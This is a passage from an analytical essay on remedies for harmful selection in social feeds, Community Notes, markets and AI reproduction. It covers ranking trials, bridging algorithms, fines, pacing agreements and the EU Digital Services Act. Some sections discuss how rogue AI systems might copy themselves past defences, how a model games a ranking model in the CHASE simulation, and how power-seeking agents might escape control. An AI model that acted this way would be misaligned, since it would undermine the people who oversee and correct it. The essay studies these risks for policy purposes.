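A feed selects for replies and clicks because its formula rewards them, so the most direct remedy is a different formula. Milli and colleagues simulated one using about 20 tweets that each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than Twitter's own ranking, but partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side were dropped, while attacks on the other side stayed. Many tweets had tied scores, and when they broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, users got just as much of what they wanted without the echo chamber.

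Epstein's team found that X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' values, and has built a browser extension that reorders the feed by those values. The team also warns that feeds reordered this way could merely echo their users' tastes, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on people's real Bluesky feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more to constructive posts. Its users saw less toxicity and outrage than users of the engagement feed, and after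 the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed did not detectably change what participants posted, liked or shared.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger trial on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the feeds of people in five groups and left a control group's alone, with 9,386 participants in all, over six months. The five rankings did the following:

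- moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- did the same and also moved down insults and outrage
- replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value
- added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics

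Across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. The statistical evidence is thin. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. However, Piccardi's earlier experiment on X found a similar change of 2.1 points. Only the second and fifth rankings had a clear effect by themselves, which leaves out the fourth, the one that comes closest to rewarding approval across divided groups.

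The trial also measured what a platform would lose. Participants spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that defied stereotypes. If these figures hold for whole platforms, competition leaves companies considerable room to change their rankings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had found at least one survey-based prediction that correlated with users staying longer, though no clear public evidence of this was known. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, Jason Burton and colleagues, who tested alternative algorithms in an online experiment, think that platforms may still hesitate to adopt them and that regulation may be necessary.

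Like the earlier feed experiments, neither trial could show how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger improvement if a platform changed everyone's feed, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to write more constructively. But they would also have a reason to fake constructiveness. In the simulation *CHASE* (2026), one language model repeatedly rewrote documents to raise their ranking by a second model, which applied a fixed standard. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank well became a worse guide to its quality, as judged by a third model. A platform that rewards signs of compassion will probably get more posts that sound compassionate, and will have to keep checking its formula against what readers say.

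### Approval across divided groups

Community Notes offers a longer record of selection by approval across groups, though it selects corrections and not ordinary posts. Under its original rule, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. On 28 February 2022, X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

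Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is the user's general leniency. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for shared viewpoints, and X displays the note if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. All 80 approve of note A but only four of the 20 do, so it has 84% approval and passes the old rule. Three quarters of each camp approve of note B, so it has 75% approval and fails. If the camps are equally lenient and sit equally far from the middle of the scale, the model attributes the gap between A's average ratings, 1.0 in the large camp and 0.2 in the small one, to viewpoint. It scores A at the midpoint, 0.6, and B at 0.75, so a large camp can no longer get a note passed by numbers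 alone.

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, including those who had taken part in both periods, so new members do not explain the whole change. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. This may be because newcomers earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and a note is easier to reject than to approve. A rater needs only one flaw to reject it but should check its sources before approving it. If so, X has accidentally selected for fault-finding. Ten outside judges gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is observational, so other changes at X may have contributed.

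Requiring agreement between camps also leaves many posts uncorrected. Only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and the note appears 26 hours after the post on average. Half of a post's reposts occur within about six hours. If reposting keeps halving at that rate, about 95% of it is over by the time the average note appears. Divisive posts are less likely to get a note that both camps accept, so notes work least well where false claims may do the most political damage. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that organised raters can also fake agreement between camps to some extent, and X has added defences against this.

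AI systems are good at satisfying the new rule. X began accepting notes from automated accounts in 2025. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that these accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and that 18% of their notes earned helpful status, more than double the human rate. Human raters still choose which notes appear, but eight automated accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

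### Charging for neglected harms

Where variants compete for money, people can change their fitness by putting a price on whatever the market leaves out. A fish farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, so a monthly fine larger than that would keep the filters running, and the authority wouldn't need to know which farmers are honest.

The Price equation shows how large such a charge has to be. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market with a charge for tokens, accuracy fell because accurate agents used more of them. Suppose the market also rewards accuracy at a rate $c$, so that fitness is $w = a - bx + cz$, where $x$ is token use and $z$ is accuracy. Then

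$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) + c\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Selection raises accuracy only if the fine for a wrong answer, $c$, is greater than $b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$, the cost of the extra tokens that usually accompany more accuracy. If one more percentage point of accuracy comes with four more tokens at 1 unit each, the fine has to be more than 400 units. A smaller fine slows the decline in accuracy but doesn't stop it. Pilgrim and colleagues tested the token charge and the fine in separate markets, so they did not check this prediction.

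Fines are difficult to apply to harms that are hard to measure. An inspector can test water, but nobody can easily measure whether a chatbot has made its users worse at thinking for themselves. Christiano's warning about goals that are easy to measure applies to fines as much as to profits. Courts can help by awarding damages for harms that no regulator listed in advance, but they need a victim who can show who caused the harm. Raising penalties doesn't remove the need for better measurement, because harsh penalties combined with frequent mistakes can favour systems that only seem to comply.

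### Controlling what gets copied

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI systems to reproduce only under central human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because anything less selects for systems that can escape it. An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution* (2021), makes a similar proposal for robots that evolve. Only a few central facilities would build new ones, so that people could limit the number of robots, test them before release and halt the process.

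Defences may not have to be perfect to keep a rogue system from spreading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system tries to copy itself 50 times a month and defences stop 99% of attempts. It leaves half a copy on average, so its line dies out. A variant that defences stop only 95% of the time leaves 2.5 copies on average and spreads. Defenders therefore need to hold every variant below an average of one copy, including variants they have not yet seen. They also can't easily control models that anyone can download.

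Rana and Singh try to make the idea enforceable. They would have regulators look for five properties in an AI system and whatever surrounds it:

1. It can create new instances without a person.
2. Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
3. Something varies them, such as rewriting or further training.
4. Rewards, customers or a need to avoid detection favour some variants over others.
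5. The system can act on the world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

In a short letter, Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of each system's ancestry. Before release, developers would have to show that the system can't obtain computing power or deploy itself unsupervised, that they can revoke every variant, and that it shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions. The letter reports no trial of the proposal, and most of its thresholds are prohibitions, which leaves open how much of the five properties together is too much.

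In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, prompts were inherited and reworded, and agents were under pressure to make a profit, but the agents could not copy themselves or act outside the market. The market still filled up with agents that gave wrong answers. A regulator who waited for all five of these properties would therefore miss drift in which people do the copying. Even in such cases, ancestry records showing which prompts and models descend from which would let researchers use the Price equation to separate selection from alteration, which they can rarely do now.

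*Persona Parasitology* proposes filtering texts about chatbot personas out of training data, and limiting what models remember or how readily they adopt a character that a user describes. The evidence for limiting memory is mostly the timing of the boom in spiral personas, which the update to GPT-4o could explain equally well. Limiting memory would also take a useful feature away from people who have never met a persona, and filters that look for spirals would favour personas that don't use them. Douglas worries that interventions could do more harm than the personas do, and expects that training models to deny having a persona would mostly fail. He would prefer selection to favour personas that are good for their users, though he admits that these may be hard to tell from ones that only seem good.

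### Agreements among rivals

Critch proposes that competitors agree to compete less. If a deal bound all the boards in his story, each could restore the slow meetings with its automated chief executive without losing business. Such a deal needs a way to detect cheating and may conflict with laws against cartels, which is one reason he wants more research on bargaining, fairness and transparency. One reader replied that if each AI system served its owner well, people could let those systems work out how to cooperate.

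In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

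In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

So rivals can say in public that they would all like to go slower, which many accounts of competition treat as the hard part, but saying so does not bind them to anything. Both the employees and Amodei turned to governments, which fits Bostrom's and Critch's view that competitors need someone else to enforce a bargain. A company could also evade a waiting period by building several slightly stronger models in a row and saying that none of them was much stronger. A law in one country would not stop companies elsewhere, which is presumably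 why the letter calls for an international effort.

Axios also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since companies can use an agreement to slow down to keep out newcomers. Amodei's plan puts its duties on the leading companies, including his own, and would let the government stop their work, which counts against the charge. But a smaller company trying to catch up might find the same tests harder to afford. Whether the plan would favor the leading companies depends largely on who decides which training is risky.

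### Protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people are losing. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions AI makes, the share of popular culture it creates, and how complex laws are becoming. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work.

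Kulveit and colleagues expect limits like these to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt the limits may become the strongest. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their longer-term options include faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for the people they represent and can keep up with the competition.

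Sahoo has a more detailed proposal for culture, built around an index of human influence:

$$\text{index} = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d$$

Each $\pi$ runs from 0 to 1. The first three measure the share of people's attention to culture that goes to human work, the share of curation that has meaningful human oversight, and the share of people's social time spent with other people. The last compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human culture. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would set the weights $w$ and issue binding rules. If any part of the index fell too far within a year, regulators would have to investigate.

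The index's component scores matter more than its total, because a single number can hide differences between them. In May 2026, Community Notes would have scored about 0.5 for human production, assuming readers paid equal attention to every visible note, but high for human selection, because people still rated the notes. Companies could also game the index. Sahoo counts curation as human only if someone has authority to overrule the algorithm and does so at some minimum rate, so a platform could meet that rate by paying staff to overturn choices that don't matter.

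The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, much more slowly than AI changes, so Sahoo would require approval before anyone releases a new kind of cultural AI. Sahoo proves that a new application causes no cultural disempowerment while it awaits approval, but this is because nobody can use it yet, which also means nobody benefits from it. No country has tried the scheme, and Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies.

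### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already covers selection on large platforms. It requires any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" that come from its design and algorithms, including risks to elections, public debate and mental health. The platform must also offer at least one version of its feed that does not use a profile of the user. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

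The duty to assess systemic risk suits the problem because it covers harm that no single post causes. The right to a feed without profiling is weaker because it only gives users an option. About three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' American participants were using X's ranked feed when the study began, even though the chronological one was available. If Europeans choose similarly, creators will keep writing for the ranked feed. Users who switch will also still follow the accounts that the ranking led them to follow.

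Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, but not for its ranking. In January 2026 it widened its investigation of X's recommender system. The next month it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law by being addictive. That finding directly challenges selecting for engagement. Private groups can also use the act. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an Amsterdam court order requiring Meta to stop undoing Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling.

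### Power and lost benefits

Whoever sets the criterion for selection gains power over everything that competes to meet it. Two of the rankings in Stray and colleagues' trial used Google's software to recognise compassion and outrage, and another used a language model's prediction of what Republicans and Democrats would value. This matters little in a browser extension, but if a government required one such classifier on every platform, its mistakes would shape public debate across the country. Rewarding agreement also puts unpopular causes at a disadvantage, and some causes that most people now support once offended nearly everyone.

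Central control of AI reproduction would concentrate power even more, since the same authority could decide who gets to have capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with a state that taxes AI profits and shares out the money, which would support people who lose their wages but make them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Davidson's fear that a few people will end up with nearly all the power therefore applies to some remedies as well as to AI. Rules that several independent bodies can inspect and reverse are safer than rules one body controls, even if they work less well.

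Keeping people in a job that AI does better also has a downside. X could make Community Notes human-written again by banning automated accounts, but raters find those accounts' notes helpful more than twice as often as notes written by people. A ban would probably leave more false posts uncorrected, at least until people wrote replacements. The case for a human check is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse, or where people would otherwise lose the ability to do the work themselves.

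### Remedies that also work against agents

People who doubt that selection is the main danger may still want some of these measures, because several would also help against an AI system that seeks power.

| Remedy | If selection is the danger | If a power-seeking agent is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings based on considered preferences | Changes which posts spread | Helps little, unless the agent needs the feed to persuade people |
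| Charges for neglected harms | Changes which practices pay | Deters an agent only if it expects to be caught and to pay |
| Limits on self-copying, with variants that people can revoke | Helps where systems copy themselves, but not where people copy them | Stops an escaped system from multiplying |
| Records of ancestry | Show which traits are spreading, and why | Help investigators find relatives of a dangerous system |
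| Pacing agreements with outside tests | Reduce the penalty for caution | Give researchers time to find and fix the problem |
| Human staff in essential institutions | Keep institutions dependent on people | Leave people in place who can refuse orders |

Records of ancestry and outside tests look like the best first steps, since they cost less than most of the other interventions and are useful whichever diagnosis is right. But they would not be enough to prevent drift. A company could document every model and pass every safety test while its customers kept rewarding it for models that flatter them.
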